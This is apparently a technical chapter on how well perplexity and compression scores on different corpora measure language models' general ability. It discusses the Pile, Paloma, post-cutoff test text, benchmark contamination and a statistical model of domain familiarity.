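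This evidence is not conclusive. F's developers may have added more text of all three kinds, and G may have a real skill, such as keeping track of variables, that improves scores only on code. To be more certain, researchers have to control what the models train on or test them on text written after their training ended.

### The Pile

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of this sort in *The Pile*. The Pile is an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text that the research group EleutherAI built for training language models. It has 22 parts, with 0.1% of the text set aside for validation and another 0.1% for testing.

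| Kind of text | Parts | Share of bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | Pile-CC, OpenWebText2 | 28.1% |
| Research | PubMed Central, arXiv, PubMed abstracts, PhilPapers, NIH grant abstracts | 27.1% |
| Books | Books3, PG-19, BookCorpus2 | 15.0% |
| Code and technical questions | GitHub, Stack Exchange | 12.7% |
| Law and patents | FreeLaw, USPTO Backgrounds | 9.8% |
| Speech, chat and email | film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, European Parliament, Ubuntu chat logs, Hacker News, Enron emails | 4.5% |
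| Encyclopedia | Wikipedia | 1.5% |
| Generated problems | DeepMind Mathematics | 1.2% |

Gao and colleagues wanted to know which parts were unfamiliar to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that had trained mostly on web pages and books. GPT-3's raw scores couldn't answer this, because the parts have different entropy floors. Ideally, they would have trained a second GPT-3 on the Pile and compared the two, but they couldn't afford it. Instead they used a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.3 billion weights, trained on about 40 GB of the Pile. For each part they calculated:

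shortfall = (GPT-3's score − small model's score on this part) − (GPT-3's score − small model's score on OpenWebText2)

The first subtraction cancels the part's entropy floor. The second removes the lead GPT-3 gets from its size, measured on web text familiar to both models. The remainder should reflect GPT-3's unfamiliarity with the part. On arXiv papers, for example, GPT-3 led by only 0.02 bits per byte, compared with 0.37 on OpenWebText2, so its shortfall was 0.35.

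The table gives some of the scores in bits per byte, with the shortfalls worked out from them.

| Part | GPT-3 | Small model trained on the Pile | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.95 | 1.43 | −0.11 |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Books3 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Hacker News | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| FreeLaw | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
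| arXiv | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| GitHub | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| PubMed Central | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Enron emails | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 2.02 | 1.52 | 0.87 |

GPT-3 did relatively badly on research, law, patents, Hacker News, code and mathematics. On mathematics, Enron emails and PubMed Central the small model had the better score outright, and on GitHub the two were practically tied, although GPT-3 had about 135 times as many weights. Familiarity can therefore outweigh an enormous difference in size. (The Enron result is less reliable, because that part's test set is only a megabyte or two, and people forward and quote emails, so some of the text may also have been in the training data.)

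The calculation assumes that a larger model would gain equally on every part if it were equally familiar with all of them. That is doubtful, because there is less to gain on a part with little excess loss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also call it puzzling that GPT-3 did relatively better on some parts than on OpenWebText2.

They also trained two more models of the same size and design on 40 GB of other text. One used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the other used CC-100, a filtered selection from it. The Pile model beat both on every part of the Pile, but by very different amounts. Its lead over the CC-100 model was 0.07 bits per byte on BookCorpus2, 1.09 on GitHub and 1.66 on mathematics.

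Gao and colleagues take the last result as a sign of better mathematical ability. It could also come from familiarity with the format. DeepMind Mathematics consists of generated questions, so a model trained on many of them can save a lot of bits by predicting their wording and the usual size of their numbers, without solving anything.

The ranking of the two web models also depended on the test. The one trained on CC-100 did better on WikiText, with a perplexity of 8.3 against 11.8, while the one trained on unfiltered Common Crawl did better on the Pile as a whole, with 1.13 bits per byte against 1.33. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because CC-100's makers discarded pages that were too unlike Wikipedia.

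### Paloma

The Pile's 22 parts are still broad. "Code" covers many programming languages, and a forum such as Reddit contains thousands of communities. Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to measure how well models predict much narrower domains. The revised version covers 546 domains from 16 sources, including 167 academic fields, 100 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), 100 programming languages, 99 websites and 49 Wikipedia topics. The rest include general web collections, tweets in two dialects, and posts from fringe forums. The first version had 585 domains, but the team dropped two sources, including the Pile, because of access restrictions. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens for validation and as many for testing.

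Magnusson and colleagues argue against using one distribution of text to represent all others. As training data grows, it includes text from more communities that write differently, and a model may not improve equally on all of them. They treat a model's loss on a domain as a rough indicator of its familiarity with the knowledge, values and social context of the people who wrote the text. A lower loss on a dialect of English, for example, suggests that the model would make a better chatbot for people who speak it. Any overall score, including Paloma's, also depends on the chosen mix of domains. They add that perplexity is more useful for seeing what a model is learning than for deciding what it should learn.

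To isolate the effect of training data, they trained six models with the same design and tokenizer, and a billion weights each, on about 150 billion tokens. Three were trained only on cleaned versions of Common Crawl (C4, mC4 and RefinedWeb). The other three were trained on the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, which also contain selected sources such as books, papers and code.

They also removed overlapping text from the training data:

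1. Split the training documents into paragraphs, and look for each paragraph in Paloma's test text.
2. Ignore matches shorter than 13 words or symbols, because short phrases recur by chance.
3. If any paragraph matches, discard the whole training document.

This filtering removed between 0.002% of documents (mC4) and 2.8% (the Pile). It is biased towards removing long, much-quoted texts, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, because they are especially likely to match. Magnusson and colleagues didn't apply it to code, where short lines repeat constantly, so scores on programming languages may still benefit from leaked text.

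The three web-only models had much more uneven scores. The perplexity of 391,171 that dominated an average earlier came from the C4 model, on arXiv papers with their typesetting commands. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have produced a perplexity of about 50,000, so the C4 model did far worse than random guessing. The RefinedWeb model reached 21,652 on Max, a programming language for music. In Magnusson and colleagues' first version, the RefinedWeb and mC4 models both exceeded 10,000 on the Ubuntu chat logs, which contain shell commands and usernames in angle brackets, while their perplexities on the Pile's other parts were in the low tens. These failures probably occurred because one set of cleaning rules had removed some kinds of text almost entirely. Testing only on ordinary web pages would not have revealed them.

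Other differences looked more like the gap between models E and F. Across the 100 subreddits, the RedPajama and Pile models differed by a nearly constant amount. But on academic fields and programming languages, the Pile model was far better than the typical model in some domains and not in others. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it had seen those particular fields and languages, and wasn't better at science and code in general. An average over all programming languages would hide the differences between them.

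Longer training didn't help on every domain. Between 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4 model on 43, while the other four models together had only six such cases. One of the domains on which the mC4 model got worse may have involved dating and sexuality, since that corpus's filters block many of the terms used to discuss them. Increasing model size helped more consistently. In the Pythia family of models, going from 160 million weights to one billion, and then to seven billion, lowered the loss on every domain, though the domain that gained most typically improved about twice as fast as the one that gained least.

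The evidence on dialects is weaker. Paloma includes tweets that a statistical model classified as African American English or White-aligned English. The larger Pythia model had a lower loss on both sets, but the smaller one, with a billion weights, still predicted 32% of the vocabulary entries in these tweets better, compared with 8.5% on the 99 websites. It did better on 78% of those entries in the African American English tweets and on 71% in the White-aligned ones. Size therefore helped somewhat less consistently for African American English. But the difference is small, and Magnusson and colleagues had not removed overlapping text from Pythia's training data.

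Comparing one model's raw scores across communities would be misleading. Perplexity was high on posts from Gab, a social network, and low on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to length, since the Gab posts are short and separate, while the 4chan posts come as whole threads, which provide more context.

### What changes the relation between two losses

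Magnusson and colleagues changed only the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, also changed the design, size, tokenizer and training settings, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. Their method was:

1. Train a model and save copies of it along the way.
2. Measure each copy's loss on two datasets, and plot one loss against the other. As the model improves, the copies form a curve.
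3. Change one thing, such as the training corpus, and train again from scratch.
4. Check whether the new copies fall on the old curve or form a new one.

The curves usually followed this formula:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the corpus in question could reach on them. K and κ set the shape of the curve. E_x and E_y depend on the training data as well as the test text, so they are not the same as the entropy floor. A model that has never seen source code may stop improving on it while its loss is still far above the floor.

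Training on a different corpus produced a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. Changing the model's size, context length or training settings had almost no effect on the curve, and changing its design or tokenizer usually had little. These changes can still make a model better or worse, but they move it along the same curve. A model's position along its curve is therefore close to what general ability means here, while which curve it falls on reflects its familiarity with the kind of text.

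The table shows losses for six models of about 420 million weights after 8 billion tokens of training. Llama is a Transformer, and Mamba has a very different design. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

| Design and training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Loss on RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.74 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.77 |
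| Llama, C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.82 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 3.85 |
| Llama, the Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.77 |
| Mamba, the Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.76 |

Changing the design moved these losses by at most 0.13, while changing the training corpus moved the loss on the Pile by up to 1.38. On RefinedWeb, which none of the six models had trained on, all the losses were within 0.11 of each other. A corpus equally unfamiliar to every model would be ideal for measuring ability but is hard to find. RefinedWeb is only roughly neutral because it consists of web pages, which all three training corpora also contain.

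One corpus may therefore be enough to compare models trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two such models with similar losses on their training data will also perform similarly on other text and on tasks. Models trained on different data can have the same average loss on text but differ on tasks. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 both averaged 3.58 over five corpora, but their average losses on the correct answers to test questions were 4.04 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 4.78 for the C4 model. Developers rarely publish their training mixtures, so most comparisons between companies' models involve different training data.

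The main limitation is scale, since most of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had about 420 million weights or fewer. One group of published models also deviated from the curve expected from their training data, perhaps because they used the same weights to encode tokens and to predict them.

### Text from before and after the training cutoff

Test text that leaks into the training data makes a model look better than it is. Magnusson and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lee and colleagues, in which models trained on near-copies of the test documents had perplexities several points lower than models that weren't. Outsiders can't remove such copies from a company's training data, but they can test the model on text from after the training cutoff, the date at which that data ends.

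Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, did this with 14 models and text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023. They used monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles, BBC front-page news, new or heavily changed files from 75 GitHub projects, and arXiv papers. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original for 2017 to 2022 and for 2023.

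| Model | Wikipedia | BBC news | Code | arXiv papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 7.42, then 7.75 | 8.13, then 8.53 | 4.16, then 4.45 | 9.28, then 9.19 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.57, then 4.67 | 7.24, then 7.99 | 3.30, then 3.76 | 8.39, then 8.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.32, then 7.54 | 7.75, then 8.11 | 4.32, then 4.46 | 9.21, then 9.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.37, then 4.00 | 6.66, then 7.37 | 3.50, then 3.77 | 8.30, then 8.24 |
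| CodeLlama 7B | 9.40, then 9.37 | 9.34, then 9.57 | 2.99, then 3.48 | 10.07, then 9.89 |
| gzip | 37.78, then 37.66 | 36.49, then 37.29 | 17.94, then 16.21 | 33.07, then 33.00 |

Gzip has no training data, so its scores change only when the text changes. It compressed the 2023 code better than the older code because the newer code was more repetitive, yet every language model did worse on the 2023 code, which suggests the models were less familiar with it. On news, gzip also did slightly worse, so some of the models' decline there may be due to harder text.

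The month-by-month results are better evidence. LLaMA's training data ends around 2020 and Llama 2's in September 2022. On BBC news, the two did about equally well until January 2020. LLaMA then got much worse, while Llama 2 stayed level until its own cutoff and then declined sharply. The articles were the same for both models, so harder text can't explain why they declined at different times.

On Wikipedia, compression worsened most for the largest models. LLaMA 65B needed 31% more space for the 2023 versions of articles than for the earlier ones, compared with 4% more for LLaMA 7B. It had compressed the earlier versions to less than half the size that LLaMA 7B did, although its advantage on news and papers was only about a tenth. The simplest explanation is that the larger model had memorized much more of these articles. Even the 2023 figures probably overstate how well it compresses unfamiliar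 text, because an article's latest version usually keeps much of its old text.

The arXiv scores didn't get worse. Li and colleagues suggest that academic style changes little over time. A dated test therefore matters most for text that is full of new names and events, or that models tend to memorize.

CodeLlama's scores reflect familiarity with both a kind of text and particular files. Meta made it by training Llama 2 further on code, which improved its scores on code and worsened them on everything else. Its compressed output was 31% smaller than the ordinary 7B model's on code from 2017 to 2022, and 22% smaller on code from 2023. Some of the original advantage probably came from training on those files or earlier versions of them, but most of it carried over to new code. A test on new code alone would still rank CodeLlama far above Llama 2, so testing on new text doesn't settle whether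 a newer model is stronger or was just trained on more code.

The split at 2023 is also imperfect. Several of the 14 models came out in the second half of that year with no published cutoff, so their training data may include some of the 2023 text. For LLaMA, the earlier period includes about two years of text written after its cutoff, which makes its decline look smaller than it was.

### Copied and AI-written text in new corpora

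Recently published text isn't always new. News sites reprint agency reports, forum users quote old posts, and programmers copy files into new projects. Suppose that 5% of a new corpus is copied from older text, that ordinary text takes 0.60 bits per byte, and that a model that has memorized the copied text needs only 0.05 for it. That model's score is then about 0.03 lower than it would be without the memorization, which is nearly as much as the gap between Llama 2 70B and Mixtral on web pages. Removing near-duplicates within the new corpus doesn't solve this, because the originals are in the training data.

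AI-written text causes a different problem, because it favors the model that wrote it. If model A writes a text by drawing each token from its own probabilities, the average loss of any model B on that text is:

loss of B = entropy of A's output + divergence between A and B

Model B's expected loss on text sampled from model A is the entropy floor plus B's excess loss, which is zero only if B gives the same probabilities as A. So no model, however capable, can have a lower expected loss than A on A's own text.

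For example, suppose that people end a certain sentence in one of two ways equally often. Model A produces the first ending 90% of the time, while model B gives each ending a 50% chance. B uses 1 bit for the ending, whoever wrote the sentence. A uses 1.74 bits on average for sentences that people wrote, but only 0.47 for sentences that A wrote. If A wrote more than about 58% of the sentences in the corpus, A gets the better score, even though B is right about how people write.

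The effect in a real corpus is probably weaker. Most AI-written text comes from assistants that had further training after the base model. They wrote it in response to prompts that the corpus doesn't include, and people often edited the result. But models from the same developer, or trained on similar AI-written text, may share some of the advantage.

AI-written text can also make a whole corpus easier to predict. Developers often set their models to favor probable tokens, which makes the output more predictable than text sampled from the models' full probabilities. If the share of such text grows each year, scores on that year's web pages may improve without any progress in the models. Scoring the same old model on each new corpus gives a partial check. If its score improves, the text has probably become easier. The text may also have become easier if the score stays the same, because the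 old model's unfamiliarity with new names and events can hide the change.

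## How well a corpus predicts the abilities it resembles

Familiarity with a kind of text makes general ability harder to measure, but it can also be worth measuring. A model that trained on a lot of Python is probably also better at writing it. A test corpus might therefore predict performance on tasks best when it resembles those tasks. Huang and colleagues tested this with 31 base models and 12 task benchmarks.

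### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

One study paired each of three abilities with a corpus that resembles it. It tested 19 general models, with 6 to 72 billion weights each, on all three abilities. It tested nine code models only on coding and three mathematics models only on mathematics.

| Ability | Test corpus | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
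| Knowledge and common sense | web pages | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | 19 | −0.94 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | 28 | −0.94 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | mathematics papers from arXiv | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math | 19 | −0.95 | 3.1 points |

The correlation compares bits per character on the corpus with the average score on the benchmarks, and the typical error is how far models lie from a straight line through the results. Averaging all three corpora and all 12 benchmarks gives a correlation of −0.93. Single benchmarks also fit well, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.95. Huang and colleagues hadn't expected this, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can move a benchmark score by several points. (For coding, Xuyang and colleagues later found that a logarithmic curve fits newer models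 better than a straight line.)

These correlations are high, but they are less useful for comparing two similar models. In the published scores, an improvement of 0.01 bits per character on web pages goes with about 1.4 more points on the knowledge benchmarks. Llama 2 70B's loss on web pages was 0.032 bits per character lower than Mixtral 8x7B's, which predicts a lead of about 4.5 points, but Llama scored 63.1% and Mixtral 63.2%. Losses on the other two corpora ranked this pair correctly. Mixtral had the lower loss on both, and it scored higher on coding (39.1% to 30.4%) and mathematics (48.9% to 40.4%).

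### Pairing a corpus with the wrong task

Huang and colleagues also mismatched the pairs on purpose. They compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, and knowledge scores with compression of code, and found a clearly weaker fit both times. They show this in a graph, but one can calculate the correlations from their tables:

| Benchmarks | Matching corpus | Mismatched corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
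| Mathematics (16 general models) | −0.97, mathematics papers | −0.79, web pages |
| Knowledge (19 general models) | −0.94, web pages | −0.83, Python code |

For mathematics, the matching corpus accounts for 93% of the variation in scores, and web pages account for 63%. Web pages predict the scores much less accurately but are still useful.

Choosing a programming assistant by its loss on web pages can favor a model that is worse at coding. Llama 2 7B predicted web pages better than Qwen 7B (0.612 against 0.645 bits per character) and scored one point higher on knowledge. But Qwen predicted Python better (0.309 against 0.354), and its coding score was almost twice as high (26.9% against 13.8%).

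A closer match between corpus and benchmark seems to help too. MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many academic subjects, had a correlation of only −0.89 with web pages. Huang and colleagues suspected that web pages were too unlike exams, so they tried a small collection of textbooks and got −0.93. Among the coding benchmarks, the best fit was −0.95 for DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. The GitHub code came mostly from data-science and machine-learning projects. With so few models, differences of this size could be chance, but both go in the expected direction. A weak fit can have other causes too. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had the weakest correlation of all at −0.88, probably because many models already scored above 80%, which left little room for their scores to differ.

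Some tasks call for two abilities at once. In program-aided problem solving, a model answers a word problem by writing a short program, which a computer then runs. Huang and colleagues tested models this way on GSM8K. Compression scores on a mix of Python code and mathematics papers fit the GSM8K results better than compression scores on either corpus alone.

The corpus doesn't have to be large. Huang and colleagues varied the amount of web text from 50,000 to 100 million characters, and the correlation with knowledge scores stopped improving at about 3 million, roughly the length of five or six novels. That much text was enough to place 19 very different models along a line, but separating two models of similar ability may take more.

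The text that most closely matches a benchmark is its own answer key. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured bits per byte on the correct answers to benchmark questions and compared the signal-to-noise ratio of this measure with that of the usual scores. The ratio is higher when the differences between models are large compared with random fluctuations. Switching to bits per byte raised it from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The gain was largest for small models on hard tasks. A model that never solves a problem always scores zero, but the probability it assigns to the correct solution can still rise from one version to the next. Using an answer key gives up one of the main advantages of a test corpus, though, because somebody has to write the questions and answers first.

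### When benchmark scores mislead

A model can lie far from the line because its loss is misleading or because its benchmark score is. Huang and colleagues excluded three models from the mathematics results for the second reason. They checked whether the models had seen the benchmark questions in training:

1. Take a question and look up the probability the model gives to each token.
2. Keep the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.
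3. Average their negative logarithms. If even the most surprising tokens didn't surprise the model much, it has probably seen the question before.

Qwen 7B and Yi 6B had the same loss on mathematics papers, 0.483, but Qwen scored 35.3% on the mathematics benchmarks and Yi 28.0%. Huang and colleagues concluded that Qwen may have trained on the practice questions of GSM8K and MATH, and even on the test questions of MATH, because the three Qwen models had far lower values than the others on both benchmarks.

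Excluding Qwen improves the fit, as removing any outlier would, but the exclusion rests on separate evidence and doesn't change much. With Qwen included, the correlation for the general models is −0.90 instead of −0.97. The DeepSeek Coder models also scored higher on HumanEval and MBPP than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had trained on private data resembling the tests, but they had no way to check this and kept the models in.

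The format of a test also affects the correlation. MMLU is normally multiple-choice, but some developers train their models on multiple-choice questions, so Huang and colleagues showed the models only the question and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. In the multiple-choice format, Yi and Qwen models scored about 20 points higher on average, while Falcon 7B scored 14 lower. The correlation with web text works out at only −0.66 in that format, compared with −0.89 when the models saw only the question.

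*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar problem with two mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA are supposed to measure the same ability, but they ranked the same models quite differently. The two rankings became much closer when every model was given a short round of reinforcement learning on the task before the test. Some of the disagreement between a corpus and a benchmark may therefore come from the benchmark.

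The models in Huang and colleagues' study are also old. The newest is from early 2024, and the test text is from June to October 2023, so the latest models may have trained on some of it. Jamba, one of the newest, had the lowest loss on Python of any general model, but three others with a higher loss were better at coding. Having trained on the test text is one possible reason. The study also covers only models that were already competent at the tasks, and Huang and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold for models that haven't acquired the ability yet.

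### Finding the websites that track a benchmark

Huang and colleagues matched corpora to tasks by common sense and left open how to find the best match automatically. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, developed a way to do this for thousands of websites at once. They designed the method to choose training text, but it can also be used to find test text on which perplexity tracks a given benchmark.

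They collected 90 public models and measured each one's bits per byte on pages from 9,841 websites. They then assumed that a model's error rate on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of its losses:

error rate = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + noise)

Here x₁ is the model's loss on the first website, θ₁ is the weight of that website, and so on. The function f can have any shape as long as it always rises. The problem is that 90 models are far too few to fit 9,841 weights together, so Thrush and colleagues rate each website separately:

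1. Rank the models by their loss on the website, with rank 1 for the lowest.
2. Take two models and subtract the rank of the one with fewer benchmark errors from the rank of the other.
3. Do this for every pair and add up the results.

Suppose that models P, Q and R make errors on 20%, 30% and 40% of a benchmark's questions, and that they are also ranked by their loss on each site, lowest first. For each pair of models, the rank of the one with fewer errors is subtracted from the rank of the other, and the differences are added up. If the order on a cooking site is P, Q, R, the differences for P and Q, Q and R, and P and R are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. If the order on a car forum is Q, P, R, the differences are −1, 2 and 1, for a total of 2, so the cooking site tracks the benchmark better. Using ranks instead of losses prevents a single model with an enormous loss on one site from dominating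 the result.

To test the method, Thrush and colleagues held out a fifth of the models at a time and predicted how they would rank on eight benchmarks. These included LAMBADA and four translations of it. The chosen websites accounted for 78% to 93% of the variation, depending on the benchmark.

Choosing websites mattered surprisingly little. The average loss over all 9,841 sites accounted for between 75% and 92%. The chosen sites did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.035), but the gain never exceeded about four percentage points, and no single comparison was statistically significant.

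In a later experiment, Thrush and colleagues rated sources of web text by how closely their rankings of models agreed with an average of 22 benchmarks. Perfect agreement is about 0.33 on this scale. In a collection that others had already filtered for quality, every source rated between 0.23 and 0.33, and most were above 0.29, so nearly any part of the collection would have ranked the models well. In unfiltered web text, the ratings ran from −0.07 to 0.32, so some sources were useless for this purpose.

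This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that the choice of corpus mattered. Part of the explanation is that web pages resemble each other more than they resemble code. Another part is the choice of models, which ranged from 33 million to 9 billion weights and included many copies of a single Pythia model saved at different points in its training. These copies learned from the same data, so they differ mainly in how long they had trained, and a later copy usually does better on almost any text. Including them makes all websites look more alike than they would with a set of unrelated models.

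The method was least accurate for models with unusual training data, such as code, several languages or text written by GPT-4. Unusual model designs, such as Mamba, did not reduce its accuracy in this way. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared losses on two corpora.

### Nineteen newer models

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) studied much more recent models. It tested 19 open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They have between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine.

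Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version. This matters more for recent models, because Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, found that their more elaborate later training worsens their predictions of ordinary text more than it did for older models. Ivanov then compared the loss with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. He fitted this formula:

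index = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation, but not from the loss alone, because it also uses the release date. For two models whose base versions have the same loss, it predicts that the one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Roughly half of that progress (52% by Ivanov's estimate, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened without any improvement in prediction. The probable causes are better training after the base stage and more computation when the model answers.

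He measured the loss on three mixes of text, each combining three datasets: web pages, code and miscellaneous. All the text was from after the models' training cutoffs. The losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and each mix gave nearly the same estimate. Losses on single datasets also correlated, but not always as strongly.

For these models, code was about as good a test corpus as web pages. But the index measures overall ability. Ivanov didn't compare each mix with programming and knowledge tests separately, so his result doesn't contradict what Huang and colleagues found with mismatched pairs.

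### Why the spread of the models matters

A simple model explains much of the remaining difference between these studies. Suppose that a model's score on any domain is the sum of two parts. One is its general strength, which is the same for all domains. The other is specific to the domain and independent of everything else, and it comes mostly from familiarity:

score = general strength + domain part

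Let g be the standard deviation of general strength across the models being compared, meaning roughly how much they typically differ from the average. Let e be the standard deviation of the domain part. Two domains share only the general strength, so the covariance of their scores is g². The variance of each score is g² + e². The correlation between the two domains is therefore:

correlation = g² / (g² + e²)

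Averaging three domains leaves the general strength as it is but cuts the variance of the domain part to e²/3, because independent differences partly cancel out. This gives a higher correlation between two mixes of three domains each:

| Spread of general strength | Correlation of two single domains | Correlation of two mixes of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g is four times e | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| g is twice e | 0.80 | 0.92 |
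| g equals e | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| g is half of e | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The correlation between scores on two corpora therefore depends on which models are compared. Comparing a tiny model with a huge one makes g large, so almost any text ranks them correctly. When the models are the same size and come from several companies, g is small and the ranking depends on the text.

Huang and colleagues' figures allow a test of this, because seven of their 19 general models have 6 or 7 billion weights. If the simple model is right, restricting the comparison to these seven should shrink g and leave e about the same. The covariance of two scores estimates g², and their average variance minus that covariance estimates e². The table gives g and e in bits per character.

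| Pair of corpora | Correlation, 19 models | Correlation, 7 models | g, 19 then 7 | e, 19 then 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages and Python | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.033, then 0.013 | 0.020, then 0.022 |
| Web pages and mathematics papers | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.034, then 0.017 | 0.016, then 0.017 |
| Python and mathematics papers | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.038, then 0.029 | 0.012, then 0.012 |

The prediction holds for all three pairs. The domain part hardly changed, while the spread of general strength fell by 25% to 60%. The values of g and e don't reproduce every correlation exactly, because the formula assumes that scores vary equally on both corpora. With only seven models, the exact numbers mean little.

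The table also shows where the simple model fails. If general strength were the same for all domains, g would be the same in every row. Among the seven models, g is about twice as large for Python paired with mathematics papers as for either paired with web pages, so Python and mathematics papers must share something that web pages lack. Perhaps developers who include a lot of code in their training data also include a lot of technical papers, or the two kinds of text require similar skills.

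Even a matching corpus predicts ability less reliably when the models are similar. For the same seven models, the correlation between loss on web pages and knowledge scores is −0.81, compared with −0.94 for all 19. Without Mistral 7B, which was the best of the seven on both measures, the correlation weakens further to −0.67.

### Predicting the cost of a mismatch

The simple model also predicts how much a mismatched corpus should cost. Suppose a benchmark depends on general strength and on the same domain part as its matching corpus, plus some noise. Then:

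mismatched correlation = matching correlation × correlation between the two corpora

Mathematics scores correlate at −0.97 with scores on the matching corpus, which correlate at 0.86 with scores on web pages across the same 16 models. Multiplying the two predicts a correlation of −0.83 between mathematics and web pages, close to the actual −0.79. The same method predicts −0.69 for knowledge and Python, but the actual figure is −0.83, so Python tracks knowledge more closely than predicted. One explanation is that part of a model's score on web pages reflects familiarity with material the knowledge benchmarks don't test, such as product descriptions and page menus. Llama 2 70B would be an example, since it had by far the best score on web pages but no lead in knowledge.

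For Ivanov's 19 models, g was probably large. The biggest had about 125 times as many weights as the smallest, compared with a factor of 12 for Huang and colleagues' general models, and Ivanov's models came out over 18 months of fast progress. Mixing three datasets would have raised the correlations further, which fits his finding that single datasets agreed less. A model's familiarity with code presumably affects its losses on all three code datasets to some extent. Averaging can't remove that shared effect, so the gain from mixing was probably smaller than in the table of worked examples. Developers' training mixtures may also have become more alike, which would have shrunk e. One can't tell these explanations apart without the losses of models of similar size.

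Thrush and colleagues provide some direct evidence for general strength. The largest pattern in how their 90 models' losses differed was the average loss. Models from the same family also clustered together, as one would expect if a shared training mixture gives their losses similar domain-specific parts.

### Models that differ very little

Experiments at the other extreme keep g small on purpose. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models for Paloma with the same design and size, changing only the training text. They ranked the models by perplexity on each of 16 text sources and by score on each of eight tasks. The rankings agreed for some pairs, such as Wikipedia topics and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions), but no source's ranking agreed well with those for all the tasks.

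Noise in the task scores was part of the reason. When Magnusson and colleagues compared two successive saved copies of each of the six models, the rankings on the same task had an average correlation of only 0.51. If the ranking on a task changes that much within a short stretch of training, no corpus can predict it reliably.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports a similar result for models with different tokenizers. Bits per byte on the benchmarks' own text correlated only weakly with the benchmark scores. The scores again varied little, spreading over only 1.2 to 2.4 times the difference between repeated training runs. But noise can't fully explain the weak correlations, because the least noisy benchmark, a test of grammar, had the weakest one.

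The loss on a correct answer includes all of its bits, but the score depends on only some of them. Suppose a question has two options, "Paris" (correct) and "London", and a model gives them probabilities of 3% and 1%. The loss on "Paris" is 5.06 bits. Of these, 4.64 come from the two options getting only 4% between them, perhaps because most of the probability went to full-sentence answers. The other 0.42 bits come from the choice between the two cities, which is all the score measures. A different tokenizer could change the 4.64 bits a lot without affecting the 0.42. For the multiple-choice tests in *Tokenizer Myths*, most of the difference in bits per byte came from answer format.

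This limits the usefulness of scoring a benchmark's own answers. A corpus that matches the task very closely can reduce the part of the loss differences that comes from domain, but the differences that remain may not be the ones that affect the benchmark score.

### Other languages and specific skills

The domain part can also be very large when the corpora are in different languages. Thrush and colleagues compared websites by their losses across models and found that the clearest pattern was language. Yuan and colleagues scored 56 models on five corpora and got a different ranking on each one. Llama 3 came third of 11 model series on English PDFs but last on Chinese educational pages. Alibaba's Qwen3 came eighth on the PDFs and first on code.

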